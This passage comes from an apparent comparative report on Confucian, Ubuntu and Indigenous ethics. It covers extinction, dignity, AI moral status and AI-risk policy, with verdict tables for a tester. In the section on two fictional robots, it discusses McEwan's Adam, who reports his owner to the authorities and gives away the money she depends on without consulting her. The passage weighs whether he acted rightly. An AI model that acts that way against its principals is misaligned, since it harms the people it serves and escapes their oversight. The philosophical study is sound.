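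The proposal has at least three weaknesses. First, respecting robots to avoid degrading ourselves shows concern for our own character and would not give them moral status as this report defines it. Second, a robot that could suffer would need some protection when its team's goals required it to suffer. Kim and Strudler say that for now any idea of a good life for a robot must depend on humans. Third, Hu reports the criticism that an ethic based on roles offers too little to people in abusive or oppressive relationships, and a robot without rights could be in a similar position.

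Kim and Strudler argue that Confucian authority belongs to whoever is competent and committed to the good of everyone involved, so a robot could legitimately direct human workers. Mencius likewise held that only the benevolent should occupy high positions. The same reasoning could justify a benevolent superintelligence ruling humanity. Kim and Strudler require that people be able to object when a robot's authority becomes illegitimate, but people might be unable to make a superintelligence listen.

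Pak-Hang Wong's *Why Confucianism Matters in Ethics of Technology* argues that earlier attempts to apply Confucian values to technology neglected ritual, which communicates attitudes, forms character and has an aesthetic side. In *66* (2019), an episode of the Philosophical Disquisitions podcast, Wong discusses how robots could affect people's capacity to develop virtue. A robot that looks after an elderly father, for example, might keep him comfortable while his children lose the practice of caring for him. But rites can also train people in submission, so a Confucian designer still has to decide which habits are worth preserving.

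Liu (2023) proposes building Confucian virtues into robots and thinks this could make them artificial moral agents. Even if it did, these agents could act well without being able to suffer or having interests of their own.

### Whether an artificial descendant could continue a lineage

Qiu and Cheng give the clearest reasons for doubt, although they are writing about robot companions. The philosopher Fang Xudong had defended such robots, arguing that they could show the obedience Confucians expected of wives without oppressing any woman. Qiu and Cheng reply that early Confucians put respect at the centre of marriage. They add that robots cannot fulfil the "generative virtue" of a family, which includes biological reproduction and moral education through kinship.

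An artificial descendant would fail the biological half of that test, but it might do better on the other half if it learned a family's values, taught them to others and tended the family's graves. If cultural ties can make someone an heir, as Hourdequin and Wong's wider view of gratitude suggests, the lack of biological descent alone may not exclude it. An artificial mind of complete sincerity might also be able to nourish the world as a sage does, and so could join the triad.

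Sincerity would then be the harder requirement. Qiu and Cheng argue that people who love companion robots deceive themselves, because they treat the robot as someone who returns their feelings while knowing that it runs on algorithms. An offering to the ancestors from a machine that felt no reverence would be open to a similar objection. In response to a related worry, Kim and Strudler argue that an unfeeling robot is a hypocrite only if it pretends to have feelings. This clears the robot of dishonesty, but its offering would still lack reverence. None of these scholars claims that artificial descendants could satisfy Mencius's demand for posterity, so a tester should not assume that they could.

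### Official harmony and recent work on AI risk

Harmony is a Confucian ideal, and Wang and Wong suggest in *Epilogue* that the Confucian ethics of technology aims at harmonious technology and technological practices. Chinese leaders have made a "harmonious society" an official goal, and a government can use the word to mean that nobody should criticise it. But in the Analects, Confucius distinguishes harmony from mere agreement, and Mencius says that ministers show respect for a ruler by correcting his faults.

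Eno (2016), in *Mencius*, recounts how the king of Qi appointed Mencius as a high adviser around 314 BCE and apparently lured him into seeming to approve an attack on the neighbouring state of Yan. Mencius concluded that the king had wanted his reputation to justify the war, and he resigned. A Chinese official who calls an AI policy harmonious may also be using Confucianism's reputation to justify it, so a tester should look for a Confucian text or scholar that supports the policy itself.

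There is little Confucian work from 2025 and 2026 on whether AI could cause human extinction. Qiu and Cheng's 2025 article is about intimacy and the family. An earlier essay, Noema's *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, reports much less panic about existential risk in the East than in the West, partly because many Chinese philosophers doubted that machines would surpass human intelligence. The test holds predictions about technology fixed, so this doubt cannot count as a score of zero for measures that reduce the risk. The essay also says that some Confucian and Daoist scholars have considered treating AI systems as companions or friends.

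### Verdicts on the three questions

| Question | Confucian verdict | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Would it be wrong for people to wipe out humanity? | Yes | Stated for the killing, in Mencius's condemnation of wars of conquest; the further loss is derived from Hourdequin and Wong and from *Moral Responsibilities to Future Generations* |
| Would it be wrong for humanity to die out because everyone freely stopped having children? | Yes, and each person who chose it would be at fault | Stated for individuals, in Mencius's remark on posterity |
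| Would it be wrong for artificial minds to replace humanity? | Yes if they did so by killing; probably yes otherwise | The second part is derived from Qiu and Cheng, on the further premise that what robots cannot do for a family they cannot do for humanity |
| What grounds human dignity? | The capacity for virtue; scholars dispute whether a person can lose it | The capacity is stated by Mencius and Xunzi; dignity as an achievement is derived by Ni |
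| Do existing AI systems have moral status? | Probably not | Derived from Kim and Strudler's concession about present robots |
| Could a future artificial mind have moral status? | Possibly, with roles but without rights | Derived from Kim and Strudler, though their argument partly concerns human character |

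## Ubuntu and African relational ethics on extinction, dignity and artificial minds

Ubuntu, like Confucian thought, holds that relationships make people who they are. *African communalism, persons, and the case of non human animals* sums up this idea with the maxim *umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu*, "a person is a person through other persons".

Metz (2011) explains in *An African Theory of Moral Status* that the maxim "a person is a person through other persons" is a moral claim, rather than a truism about children needing their parents. The second "person" means someone of good character, which people become to varying degrees by relating well to others. The maxim leaves open the moral status of an infant, who has developed little of this character, and of a machine, which may never begin to develop it.

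### Personhood as an achievement

The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti held that the community, rather than any inner quality such as reason or memory, defines someone as a person. A community gradually incorporates its members, so that "the older an individual gets, the more of a person he becomes". Everyday speech reflects this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Akan Philosophy of the Person* recounts that Kenneth Kaunda, a former president of Zambia, praised Margaret Thatcher as "truly a person".

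If moral status depended on this achievement, a newborn would have very little and a cruel adult might lose it. Metz thinks Menkiti conflates moral status with virtue, since reason and memory are rival grounds for moral status, whereas humanness in the African sense is a virtue. Molefe and Muade (2024), in *Ubuntu, Umuntu and Ubuntu*, use separate words for the two. A human being, *umuntu*, may fail to attain the virtue of ubuntu but still has intrinsic worth. A tester who wants an Ubuntu verdict on human dignity should look for claims about this worth, not remarks about who is "truly a person".

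### Metz's criterion of moral status

Metz bases moral status on the capacity for communal relationships. Such a relationship has two parts. People identify with each other when they think of themselves as a "we" and pursue shared ends, and they show solidarity when they help and sympathise with each other for the other's sake. Metz compares the combination to friendship, or to love in a broad sense. The criterion is as follows:

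- A being has full moral status if it can be both the subject and the object of a communal relationship with normal human beings. A subject identifies with others and acts for their sake.
- A being has partial moral status if it can only be an object. People could then think of it as part of a "we", share its goals, sympathise with it, and harm or benefit it.
- A being that can be neither has no moral status.

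Large differences in these capacities also raise or lower a being's status, but small ones do not. "Can" means able in principle, without a change in the being's nature, so people who are asleep, drunk or in solitary confinement keep their full status.

Strictly applied, Metz's criterion gives a newborn only partial moral status, because a newborn can be the object of a communal relationship but cannot yet act for anyone's sake. It ranks above a late foetus because people can bond more easily with a baby that cries and looks them in the eye. Metz accepts a similar result for people with severe mental disabilities, who on his theory outrank animals but lack a dignity comparable to other people's. The Vatican's account of dignity rules this out. Basing status on potential instead of capacity would raise the newborn's rank, but it would also give status to an early foetus, which Metz does not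 want.

A cat is also only an object, but anyone who microwaves a live cat for fun wrongs the cat itself. Chimpanzees and gorillas rank higher because they can sympathise and cooperate to some extent, and fish rank lower.

Metz does not discuss AI in this paper, so a tester has to add premises to apply his criterion to an AI system. An object of solidarity must be able to have a better or worse life, which excludes rocks and knives. People may think of a chatbot as part of a "we", but if nothing can go well or badly for it, it is not an object in Metz's sense. A system that could help people for their own sake but had no welfare would be a subject without being an object, a combination the criterion does not cover. It is also unclear whether retraining a model changes its nature or only removes an obstacle.

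Metz imagines intelligent aliens who can befriend each other but not humans, and he would sooner rescue a creature that could befriend humans. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence that could relate only to other machines would have a lower moral status than a human being, however rich its experiences. In *How to Ground Animal Rights on African Values*, Metz (2017) responds to the philosopher Kai Horsthemke, who calls the theory anthropocentric and speciesist. Metz had earlier defended it by arguing that belonging to the human species carries no weight in itself. That answers the charge of speciesism better than the charge of anthropocentrism, since a being's status still depends on its capacity to relate to humans.

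Metz also asks, without answering, whether the theory implies that cute animals have a higher status than ugly ones. If it does, AI companies could exploit this by making their products charming. But Metz's criterion is how well people could bond with a being once they were fully informed about it, so charm that relied on a false belief in the machine's feelings would not count.

### The dead, the living and those not yet born

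In many African worldviews a community includes ancestors, who have died but remain present, as well as the living and people not yet born. The philosopher Kevin Behrens used this idea in 2012 to argue for duties to future generations, as *Moral Duties Towards Future Generations* (2026) reports. One can extend the argument to extinction:

1. Land and other shared resources belong to all the generations of a community.
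2. The living received them from their ancestors and owe them gratitude.
3. They show it by leaving an environment that can support the people who come next.
4. If the living caused human extinction, nobody would come next, and they would fail their ancestors.

Behrens was concerned with the environment, so the last step is an addition to his argument. Whether the argument condemns extinction itself depends on how literally the unborn are members of the community. If they already belong to it, extinction shuts them out and wrongs them. But Behrens wanted arguments that secular readers could accept, and those readers will probably say that people who never exist are not members of anything. On their view, the living would still breach a duty among actual members by gambling with something they held in common with their ancestors. This is enough to condemn reckless AI development, but it gives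 no reason to want trillions of descendants instead of a few million.

*Moral Duties Towards Future Generations* adds an Ubuntu argument that people not yet born merit dignity. Their dignity would require us to treat them well if they come to exist, but would not by itself require us to bring them into existence.

Desmond Tutu, the South African archbishop, came closer to condemning extinction itself when he called social harmony the greatest good. If harmony is good in itself, a world without people has lost all of it. Metz's theory does not support the further claim that extinction would wrong humanity as a whole, because a species has no goals and no life that can go better or worse. *The arc of personhood* describes the afterlife, in Menkiti's view, as social, with ancestors continuing to exist in this world. If they depend on a living community, killing everyone alive would end the ancestors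 too. A tester would need to find a scholar who draws that conclusion before scoring it.

The case in which everyone freely stops having children is easier to judge. Metz lists some obligation to marry and procreate among common sub-Saharan norms, and suggests that respect for communal relationships explains this obligation. If so, universal childlessness would violate a duty to the community even if nobody died early.

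Younas takes a more relaxed view of powerful newcomers. He claims that many African cosmologies treat powerful non-human agents as partners with mutual obligations rather than as adversaries. He names no particular people or text to support this, and a spirit that honours its obligations is a poor model for an AI system that nobody can control.

### Why Metz opposes AI that maximises utility

In a chapter of Okyere-Manu's *African Values, Ethics, and Technology* (2021), Metz gives four arguments against programming AI to produce the greatest total well-being.

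- **Dignity.** A self-driving car is carrying two critically injured passengers and can reach the hospital in time only by running over a pedestrian. Killing one to save two would violate the pedestrian's right to life.
- **Group rights.** Foreign powers enslave a small African people to extract minerals, and the many who profit gain more than the few lose. A utility-maximising weapon would side with the oppressors, but a people has a right to resist domination.
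- **Family first.** A household robot should save its owner's mother before a visitor, even if the visitor is younger and healthier.
- **Self-sacrifice.** A parent may set a robot to rescue a sick child first in a fire, even if saving the parent would do slightly more good overall.

The first two reasons also limit what governments may do to reduce extinction risk. But Metz says only that human rights may not be violated for a marginally greater good, which leaves open whether they may be violated when humanity's survival is at stake. The third reason, like graded care in Confucianism, weakens any case for safety work that depends on counting distant future lives. None of the four reasons requires AI to have a mind, and Metz is willing to treat AI as a tool of its designers.

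### Relationality in place of rationality

Sabelo Mhlambi's criticism of AI isn't limited to one way of programming it. The start of his abstract, reproduced in the Living Library's *From Rationality to Relationality*, traces the development of AI to the Western view of personhood as rationality. Mhlambi starts from relationships instead. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), he concludes that the harms of AI, especially of automated decisions, are fundamentally violations of relational personhood. On this view, a system that refuses someone a loan could wrong them even if its calculation were correct, because it cuts them off from the people who should be accountable to them.

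Mhlambi also told an interviewer that building AI in keeping with ubuntu will often be slow because seeking fairness and consensus takes time, and added, "But that's fine" (Berkman Klein Center, 2020). He was describing how developers should work, so his remark is weaker than support for a government-enforced pause.

African scholars have recently paid more attention to chatbots than to superintelligence. *Ubuntu, generative AI and machine-mediated relationships in South Africa* (Naidoo, 2026) asks what becomes of relational personhood when people spend much of their time with machines that simulate human social life but do not share in it. According to an article in Stuff, generative AI also raises the question of who gets access to human beings. If people become persons through other persons, replacing a nurse or teacher with a chatbot could harm someone even if they never notice a drop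 in quality. This is a reason to protect human relationships, but it does not directly bear on whether AI might kill everyone.

### Two fictional robots

In *The Moral Standing of Social Robots*, Jecker, Atuire and Ajei (2022) argue that a machine can belong to the community. They compare robots from two novels. In Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun*, Klara is the loyal companion of a sick girl, Josie, and becomes part of her family. In Ian McEwan's *Machines Like Me*, Adam is sentient and brilliant. He reports one of his owners, Miranda, for lying in court to convict a rapist, and gives away the money that she and her partner depend on. She goes to prison, and the couple's plan to adopt a boy becomes uncertain.

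Jecker and colleagues argue that the capacity to commune with human beings and pro-social virtues such as loyalty and kindness are each necessary for personhood and together sufficient. On this view, Klara is a person and Adam is not. A utilitarian would count Adam as a person because he can suffer, but might doubt whether Klara can.

Their account differs from Metz's in what it requires of a machine and in whether bad conduct matters. The table applies Metz's criterion to two robots he does not discuss.

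| Case | Metz | Jecker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A human being who commits genocide | Keeps full status, unless incapable of any concern for others | Not a person |
| A sentient robot that cannot form close ties | Partial status | Not a person |
| An affectionate robot whose life cannot go well or badly | Not an object; unclear if it is a subject | A person |

The philosopher John-Stewart Gordon objected that Adam did the right thing, and that a theory that denies him personhood for it must be deeply wrong. In *Two Steps Forward* (2022), Jecker and colleagues reply that Adam deliberately brought his family to grief without first discussing the matter with them. Gordon's objection still has force, because if a robot can lose its standing by exposing a crime, its standing depends on pleasing the people who have power over it.

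Jecker and colleagues nevertheless put humans first, except for humans who commit genocide. Other things being equal, they would save Josie before Klara, and even before an imaginary Klara-Q+ who relates to people better than any human could. They favor humans because we are human and stand in morally significant relationships with other humans, so aliens might reasonably choose differently.

This counts against replacing humanity with artificial minds. They also base a robot's personhood on its relationships with people and place no value on its relationships with other robots, so a world of successors without people would contain none of the relationships that count. On Metz's criterion, such successors could keep their moral status, since the absence of humans would not change their nature. Neither account supports the pro-successor view that artificial minds could carry on what mattered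 about humanity.

### Whether ubuntu is obsolete

Some African philosophers think a tester should leave ubuntu out. In *The end of ubuntu*, Matolino and Kwindingwi (2013) describe its promotion after apartheid as a project of South Africa's new black elite, who wanted to restore the dignity of the black majority and forge a black identity. The government adopted the slogan *Batho Pele*, "people first". Earlier attempts elsewhere in Africa to promote an authentic African way of life had ended in political and social failure. Matolino and Kwindingwi write of elites "reviving" ubuntu, so they aren't claiming that politicians invented it. They argue that its values depended on small, close-knit communities that industrialisation has destroyed.

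Metz (2014), in *Just the beginning for ubuntu*, concedes that politicians have misused the idea and that talk of returning to a harmonious past can silence other views. But misuse does not refute a theory, just as Social Darwinism does not refute evolution. Metz also points out that ubuntu has always included hospitality to strangers, which does not require a village where everyone knows each other. A modern state can also show ubuntu, because officials who apply impartial rules, though they may seem cold, enable it to care for millions of people.

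Metz's reply succeeds against the claim that ubuntu cannot apply to a modern society, but it is less effective against the worry that ubuntu has become too flexible. If both a shared harvest and an impersonal bureaucracy can express ubuntu, it clearly excludes few policies. The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) gives an example of more definite guidance. Liberal data rules let individuals consent to the use of their own data, but one person's data can affect others, so relational thinkers doubt that individuals can exercise data rights alone. Ubuntu supports this conclusion, but so do other relational frameworks.

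For the test, official slogans about ubuntu call for the same caution as official talk of Confucian harmony.

### Verdicts on the three questions

| Question | Ubuntu verdict | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Would it be wrong for people to wipe out humanity? | Yes | Derived from Metz's account of the right to life; the breach of duty to ancestors is derived from Behrens |
| Would it be wrong for humanity to die out because everyone freely stopped having children? | Probably yes | Derived from the obligation to procreate that Metz tentatively explains |
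| Would it be wrong for artificial minds to replace humanity? | Yes | Derived from Jecker and colleagues, on the further premise that their preference for humans in a rescue extends to humanity |
| What grounds human dignity? | Disputed: the capacity for communal relationships, actual membership of a community, or a vital force that comes from God | The first derived by Metz, who reports the other two as traditional views |
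| Do existing AI systems have moral status? | Probably not | Derived from Jecker and colleagues, who say that today's robots are not like Klara |
| Could a future artificial mind have moral status? | Yes, if it can take part in human relationships | Derived by Jecker and colleagues; Metz's criterion would also seem to require that its life can go well or badly |

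## Indigenous perspectives on extinction, dignity and artificial minds

Indigenous thought comes from many peoples, so there is no single doctrine to score. The main ideas below come from Potawatomi, Syilx, Haudenosaunee, Lakota, Plains Cree and Hawaiian people. None of them speaks for another nation, and most of the writers decline to speak even for their own. A declaration on AI from a nation's own government would carry more authority for that nation than any of these ideas, so a tester should check for one before scoring.

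Many Indigenous traditions share Ubuntu's idea that relationships make people who they are, but extend those relationships to animals, rivers and stones. They also approach extinction differently, because some Indigenous peoples say their world has already ended once.

### Peoples who have lived through the end of a world

Whyte argues in *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene* that many Indigenous peoples have already lived through much of the global catastrophe that warnings usually place in the future, and quotes the scholar Larry Gross: "Indians survived the apocalypse." Whyte belongs to the Citizen Potawatomi Nation, according to National Observer. The Potawatomi are one of the Anishinaabe peoples of the Great Lakes, whose political authority used to shift between clans, villages and other groups as the seasons changed. The United States broke up this system in the nineteenth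 century and moved some communities to Kansas and Oklahoma, where the climate, plants and animals were unfamiliar. Whyte thinks Anishinaabe ancestors would have seen the present as a dystopia.

Whyte is writing about climate change, but one can state the argument more generally:

1. People who warn of global catastrophe fear ruined ecosystems, forced relocation and the collapse of cultures.
2. Colonial governments have already inflicted all of these on many Indigenous peoples.
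3. Anyone who presents such losses as new therefore leaves out those peoples' experience, and also leaves out who was responsible.

This conclusion is about what the warnings omit, and it gives no reason to think extinction would be acceptable. Gross's remark depends on there being survivors. Potawatomi people who had lost their homeland could still set up a nation in Oklahoma, but extinction would leave no one to do so.

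Whyte's argument is more troublesome for the concept of existential risk, which measures losses to humanity as a whole, so the destruction of one people hardly counts if everyone else survives. Someone who accepts the argument could want to prevent extinction and still think that the usual way of counting losses is badly wrong.

Mitchell and Chaudhury (2020), in *Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’*, ask whose world people expect to end. They argue that popular writing on human extinction is motivated by a desire to secure "white futures". *Audra Mitchell* (Planet Politics) describes Mitchell as a guest on Haudenosaunee, Anishinaabe and Neutral lands, so the article is not a statement of those peoples' views. Criticizing writers' motives also does not remove the danger, because an AI system that killed everyone would kill Indigenous people too.

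One of Mitchell and Chaudhury's examples is a 2008 proposal by the economist Robin Hanson to stock underground refuges with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, who would know how to live if civilisation collapsed. They read this as a plan to imprison and enslave people of colour. Hanson replies in *Bizarre Accusations* that he meant hiring them, with their consent. His reply is convincing, since nothing in the passage suggests force. But the passage doesn't mention consent either, and Hanson assumes in it that the survivors would work their way back to farming and then industry. A hunter-gatherer might want to help humanity survive without wanting to rebuild the society that took their land.

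ÓhÉigeartaigh reports a related criticism, that focusing on extinction draws attention away from catastrophes now affecting Indigenous and other marginalised peoples. That may be a good reason to spend money differently, but it would make an intervention's net effect negative only if the intervention itself took resources from those peoples.

### How appeals to emergency override consent

*Against Crisis Epistemology* (Whyte, 2020) bears more directly on AI policy. Whyte argues that people who take Indigenous land have often said that an emergency forced them to. They presume that the crisis is unprecedented, so little can be learned from the past, and urgent, so the harm done in responding to it is regrettable but acceptable.

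Whyte's cases run from the nineteenth century to the present:

- During the Cold War, Americans built dams that flooded Seneca and Lakota land, in the belief that the country needed energy and irrigation against the Soviet threat. When a dam in Oregon drowned the fishery at Celilo Falls in the 1950s, a US senator thanked "our Indian friends" for their "great donation".
- In Uganda, a Dutch foundation and the national wildlife authority planted eucalyptus at Mount Elgon to offset carbon emissions from Dutch power companies. The authority had violently evicted the Benet people after the area became a national park in 1993, and park rangers killed more than 50 people in 2004.
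- In British Columbia, planners conceived the Site C dam in ways that violated treaties. Its electricity will also push some First Nations' own renewable energy projects out of the market.

The last two were supposed to be good for the environment, which is why Whyte doesn't think good intentions are enough. In 2020 a member of the climate group Extinction Rebellion told a journalist, "We don't have time to argue about social justice."

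Whyte doesn't discuss AI here but allows that the argument may apply to other crises. It fits superintelligence uncomfortably well, since people who warn about it describe it as unprecedented and urgent. They could be right on both counts. Whyte accepts that crises can be real, and calls relocation "an actual crisis" for those who went through it, but objects to what people permit themselves to do in response.

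It applies at least as strongly to those who want to build superintelligence quickly. A government that says it must build it before a rival does is reasoning much as American politicians did about the Cold War dams. A pause differs in that it stops people from building something and needs nobody's land. But enforcing a pause could still override consent, for example if governments imposed it on nations that had no part in negotiating it.

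Whyte proposes replacing crisis thinking with "coordination", which means responding to change through relationships of care, consent and reciprocity. *Climate Action with Kyle Whyte*, by overthinkpod, discusses his later phrase for this, action at the "speed of consent". Whyte admits that such relationships take time to develop and that the damage may happen first. Suppose it takes ten years to win the agreement of every people affected by a safety measure, and a dangerous AI system could appear in three. Whyte gives no rule for what to do in the meantime. A temporary halt might provide the time, but somebody would have to impose it before everyone had agreed to it.

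Political theorists disagree about whether talk of the end of the world is too dangerous to use. According to *Apocalypse from Below*, some argue that it produces authoritarian responses to climate change, while others have recently defended its political value. Whyte's argument allows warnings about extinction. It also accepts the aim of preventing extinction, but it narrows the acceptable means.

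### Duties to the seventh generation

The best-known Indigenous principle about the future comes from the Haudenosaunee, a confederacy of nations in what is now the north-eastern United States and Canada. The principle is that people making a decision should consider how it will affect seven generations into the future, according to Schmer-Galunder's (2026) anthropological review in *Culture in the Code*. The review gives only an outsider's one-sentence summary, so a tester who wanted a Haudenosaunee verdict would need a Haudenosaunee source.

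Lakota people themselves state a similar principle. In the *Indigenous protocol and artificial intelligence position paper*, Corey Stover explains that the Lakota look ahead seven generations to make sure the earth provides for them. Stover's cousin, the artist Suzanne Kite, applies this to technology and asks builders to plan for seven generations of AI.

The seven generations principle makes more sense as a standing duty that each generation takes over from the last than as a cut-off, because no date then lies permanently outside it. At 25 to 30 years each, seven generations cover 175 to 210 years, so a cut-off would ignore a system that was going to kill everyone in 300 years. That catastrophe would fall within seven generations of people born a century from now, but by then it might be too late to prevent.

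The Haudenosaunee seventh-generation principle also gives distant descendants more weight than graded care might. If concern halved with each generation, as in the Confucian example, the seventh would count for only 1/128 as much as the present one. A decision-maker who follows the Haudenosaunee principle has to consider the seventh generation seriously. But the principle does not specify how many people there should be, so it does not support the total utilitarian's case for trillions of descendants.

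Whyte describes an Anishinaabe way of thinking about the same duty. The word *aanikoobijigan* means both ancestor and descendant. People can ask what their ancestors would think of the present, and which of today's actions later generations would thank them for. Whyte calls this a counterfactual dialogue, since neither the ancestors nor the descendants can answer. In such a dialogue, an AI developer who risked extinction would have to justify that risk to descendants who might never be born because of it.

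Providing for the seventh generation seems to presuppose that it will exist, but this does not settle whether people must have descendants at all. None of these writers considers what would happen if everyone freely stopped having children, so a tester should record that they do not address the question.

Jeannette Armstrong, a Syilx writer whom Whyte quotes, comes closest to discussing human extinction directly. Armstrong says that in Syilx teaching the gift of being human lies in taking care of the land, and that yearly ceremonies remind people of this. If humans cannot live up to it, "we're not needed here, and we won't be here." Armstrong adds that humanity has already gone a long way in that direction.

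This lesson is better understood as a warning than as a welcome for extinction, though a suffering-focused reader might take it as the latter. A community that thought its own disappearance would be no loss would have little reason to repeat the lesson every year. But Armstrong makes humanity's place conditional on how humans behave. The Thomist argument that humans are the most valuable creatures in the physical universe has no counterpart here. A plan that saved humanity by wrecking the land would defeat its own purpose.

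### Whether AI can be kin

*Making Kin with the Machines* (Lewis, Arista and colleagues, 2018) responds to a manifesto by the technologist Joi Ito, criticising it for putting human flourishing first. It argues that people should bring AI systems into their "circle of relationships" and treat them with respect and reciprocity, not as tools or slaves. Three contributors then each draw on the thought of one Indigenous people.

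Noelani Arista, a Hawaiian historian, tells the story of Hāloa, a stillborn child whose family buried him. Kalo, or taro, grew from his body and became the main food of the Hawaiian people. His younger brother, also named Hāloa, tended the plant. Hawaiians still eat kalo, and they avoid arguing at meals when poi, a paste made from it, is on the table. So a relative can also be something people use, as long as they care for it in return. Arista suggests treating AI this way and objects that developers now treat it as a slave that increases only their own power and wealth.

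Kite's Lakota contribution gives the most detail on how a made thing can relate to people. Kite writes that in Lakota thought, spirits come from elsewhere and humans cannot create them, and stones are ancestors that know things and want to help. Since computers are made of metals and minerals, anyone who forms a relationship with an AI system also forms one with the mines its materials came from.

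Kite worked out the practical side in the position paper with Stover and an aunt, Melita Stover Janis. They take the building of a sweat lodge, which the Lakota use for prayer and healing, as a model for building a computer to house an AI system.

1. **Learn first.** People tend the fire at someone else's lodge before they build their own. The computer's builders would study with experts in computing, ethics and mining.
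2. **Show a need.** A family or community must need the lodge. The builders would have to explain why anyone needs the computer.
3. **Find out who is affected.** For the lodge, this includes plants, animals, stones and spirits. For the computer, it includes the communities where the raw materials come from, and the materials themselves.
4. **Give something for what you take.** The lodge's builders offer tobacco when they gather its sixteen willows. The computer's builders would pay fair wages and restore the mined land.
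5. **Introduce it.** People hold a feast for an object that has a spirit. The builders would name the computer and present it to everyone it affects.
6. **Plan for its end.** The lodge's stones crumble and its willow returns to the earth. The builders would make the computer repairable and recyclable.

None of these steps requires proof that the computer is conscious. Kite considers it irrelevant which entities are intelligent enough to deserve relationships. Kite and the Dalai Lama both deny that engineers can manufacture a mind, but the Dalai Lama would wait to see whether one had entered the machine.

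The respect Kite asks for also seems weaker than a right to life. The Lakota cut willows, and the last step assumes the computer will one day come apart. Developers could presumably shut down a dangerous system on this model if they had a good reason and took responsibility for what they had made. But Kite's example concerns hardware and doesn't settle what people would owe to a mind that could suffer.

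The position paper by the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group is more cautious than the earlier essay. The group asks whether AI systems should have a place in the circle of relationships at all, and one of the paper's seven guidelines leaves their status to each community's protocols, the customary rules for starting and maintaining relationships. The group reports that its discussions led to a research programme called Abundant Intelligences.

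### Indigenous objections to AI as kin

The Plains Cree artist Archer Pechawis, the third author to draw on one people's thought, reports strong opposition to accepting AI systems as kin. Pechawis raised the idea at a dinner in early 2018 with guests who were mostly Native and came from several nations. Most opposed it, some vehemently. One later wrote that AI had already advanced as an "exploitative, capitalist technology", which was a bad sign for any kinship with it.

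Pechawis also asked Keith Goulet, a keeper of Cree language and knowledge, who began by working out the terms of address. A younger AI would be *nisîmis*, a younger brother or sister. Goulet would accept an AI as kin, but "with a proviso", explaining that he would treat a baby giraffe differently from his baby grandchild. He expected many Cree people to refuse outright, and Pechawis agrees.

These objections were raised at a dinner party and are reported by someone who disagrees with them, so they don't show how common such views are. They do show that AI as kin is a proposal within Indigenous thought, not its settled view. The guest's objection is also hard to answer, because a company could use the language of kinship to make an exploitative product seem like family. Whyte recalls an Anishinaabe story that warns against newcomers who show the face of kinship to hide the face of death. The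 story is about settlers, but its warning would also apply to a company that sells the secrets users tell its chatbot.

Pechawis is less worried about a rogue superintelligence destroying humanity than about powerful systems that serve governments and corporations and repeat the values behind past genocides. His view is partly a prediction about what AI will do, so it cannot be treated as a judgment that measures against extinction have no value. It does support limits on the concentration of AI power.

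### Self-determination, land and data

The other traditions mostly attach dignity to individuals. The position paper gives at least as much weight to communities, and calls for them to govern themselves and decide how others use their knowledge. Suppose an AI company builds a model of Hawaiian from voice recordings it bought from a thousand speakers. Each speaker consented, but the Hawaiian community did not. Under the paper's guideline on data sovereignty, the community must control how others collect, analyse and use its data, and decides when to share it.

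Making such data open to everyone would not solve the problem. The UBC Arts interview *Indigenous data stewardship stands against extractivist AI* explains that "openness" in technology can strengthen colonial patterns despite good intentions. A company with a lot of computing power gains far more from free data than the community that supplied it.

Collective control can also threaten individuals. The position paper includes a short story by Michael Running Wolf, a Northern Cheyenne engineer, set in a future Hawaiʻi that has regained its independence. Visitors must use an AI guide, and the state penalises people for speaking other languages in most public places and uses social credit scores to encourage respectful behaviour. The story is not a policy proposal, but it shows that a people could govern itself by methods the Vatican condemns. A tester should therefore ask separately whether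 an intervention respects a people's consent and whether it protects the individuals who belong to that people.

Consent also applies to land. Brown, Whaanga and Lewis write in *Relation-Oriented AI* that discussions of AI ethics tend to ignore where materials such as aluminium and yttrium come from and which communities are involved. In All My Relations Podcast's *Indigenous AI*, the Hawaiian scientist Keolu Fox discusses the energy that servers consume. *Indigenous-led futures in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces colonial power through every stage of an AI system's life, from mining to use. A data centre that took over a region's electricity could harm a First Nation's energy projects, as the Site C dam did.

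This matters for safety work too, because alignment researchers need computers. A people could welcome their research and still refuse the mine or data centre it relied on. The guidelines don't settle what happens when neighbouring communities disagree, for instance when one wants the jobs at a data centre that would take the other's water. Kite concedes that some of the proposals for ethical computers are not yet possible. The tester can record a plus for the research on the condition of consent, just as Catholic support for a treaty depends on permissible enforcement.

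### Verdicts on the three questions

| Question | Indigenous verdict | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Would it be wrong for people to wipe out humanity? | Yes | Derived from Whyte (Potawatomi), since killing everyone would violate care and consent; Stover (Lakota) adds a duty to provide for later generations |
| Would it be wrong for humanity to die out because everyone freely stopped having children? | Silence | Duties to later generations do not settle whether those generations must exist |
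| Would it be wrong for artificial minds to replace humanity? | Yes, if they did so by killing; otherwise silence | The first part is derived from Whyte, as above; Lewis and colleagues discuss living with AI, not giving way to it |
| What grounds human dignity? | Responsibilities to human and non-human relatives, together with each people's self-determination | The first stated by Armstrong as Syilx teaching; the second derived from the position paper |
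| Do existing AI systems have moral status? | Split | Lewis and colleagues derive duties of respect from Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota thought; most of Pechawis's guests rejected AI as kin |
| Could a future artificial mind have moral status? | Possibly, depending on the community | Derived from Goulet's conditional yes (Cree); the position paper leaves the decision to each community |

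## Comparing the verdicts with believers' opinions and religious bodies' actions

Most of the verdicts so far come from scriptures, official documents and philosophers, and many believers have read none of these sources. A tester can check the verdicts against surveys of believers and records of what religious bodies have signed and organised. This check cannot change the sign of a verdict based on Catholic teaching, because polls do not establish doctrine. Opinion matters more for Ubuntu and Confucian thought, because a scholar who describes a norm as widely shared is partly making a claim about what people believe. In any tradition, surveys also help show whether members would support a policy it favours.

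### End-times belief and willingness to act

Catholic and Muslim scholars argue that people who expect God to end the world should still take precautions, but some believers seem to reason differently. In *End-Times Theology, the Shadow of the Future, and Public Resistance*, Barker and Bearce (2013) found that Americans who believe in Christian end-times theology are less likely than others to support policies against global warming. They argue that this is because people who think life on Earth will end at a fixed time have less reason to protect it for later generations. The belief is common. In *Belief In Biblical End-Times Stifling US Climate Change Action*, Dolan (2013) quotes Barker and Bearce's figure that 76% of Republicans in their 2006 sample believed in the Second Coming.

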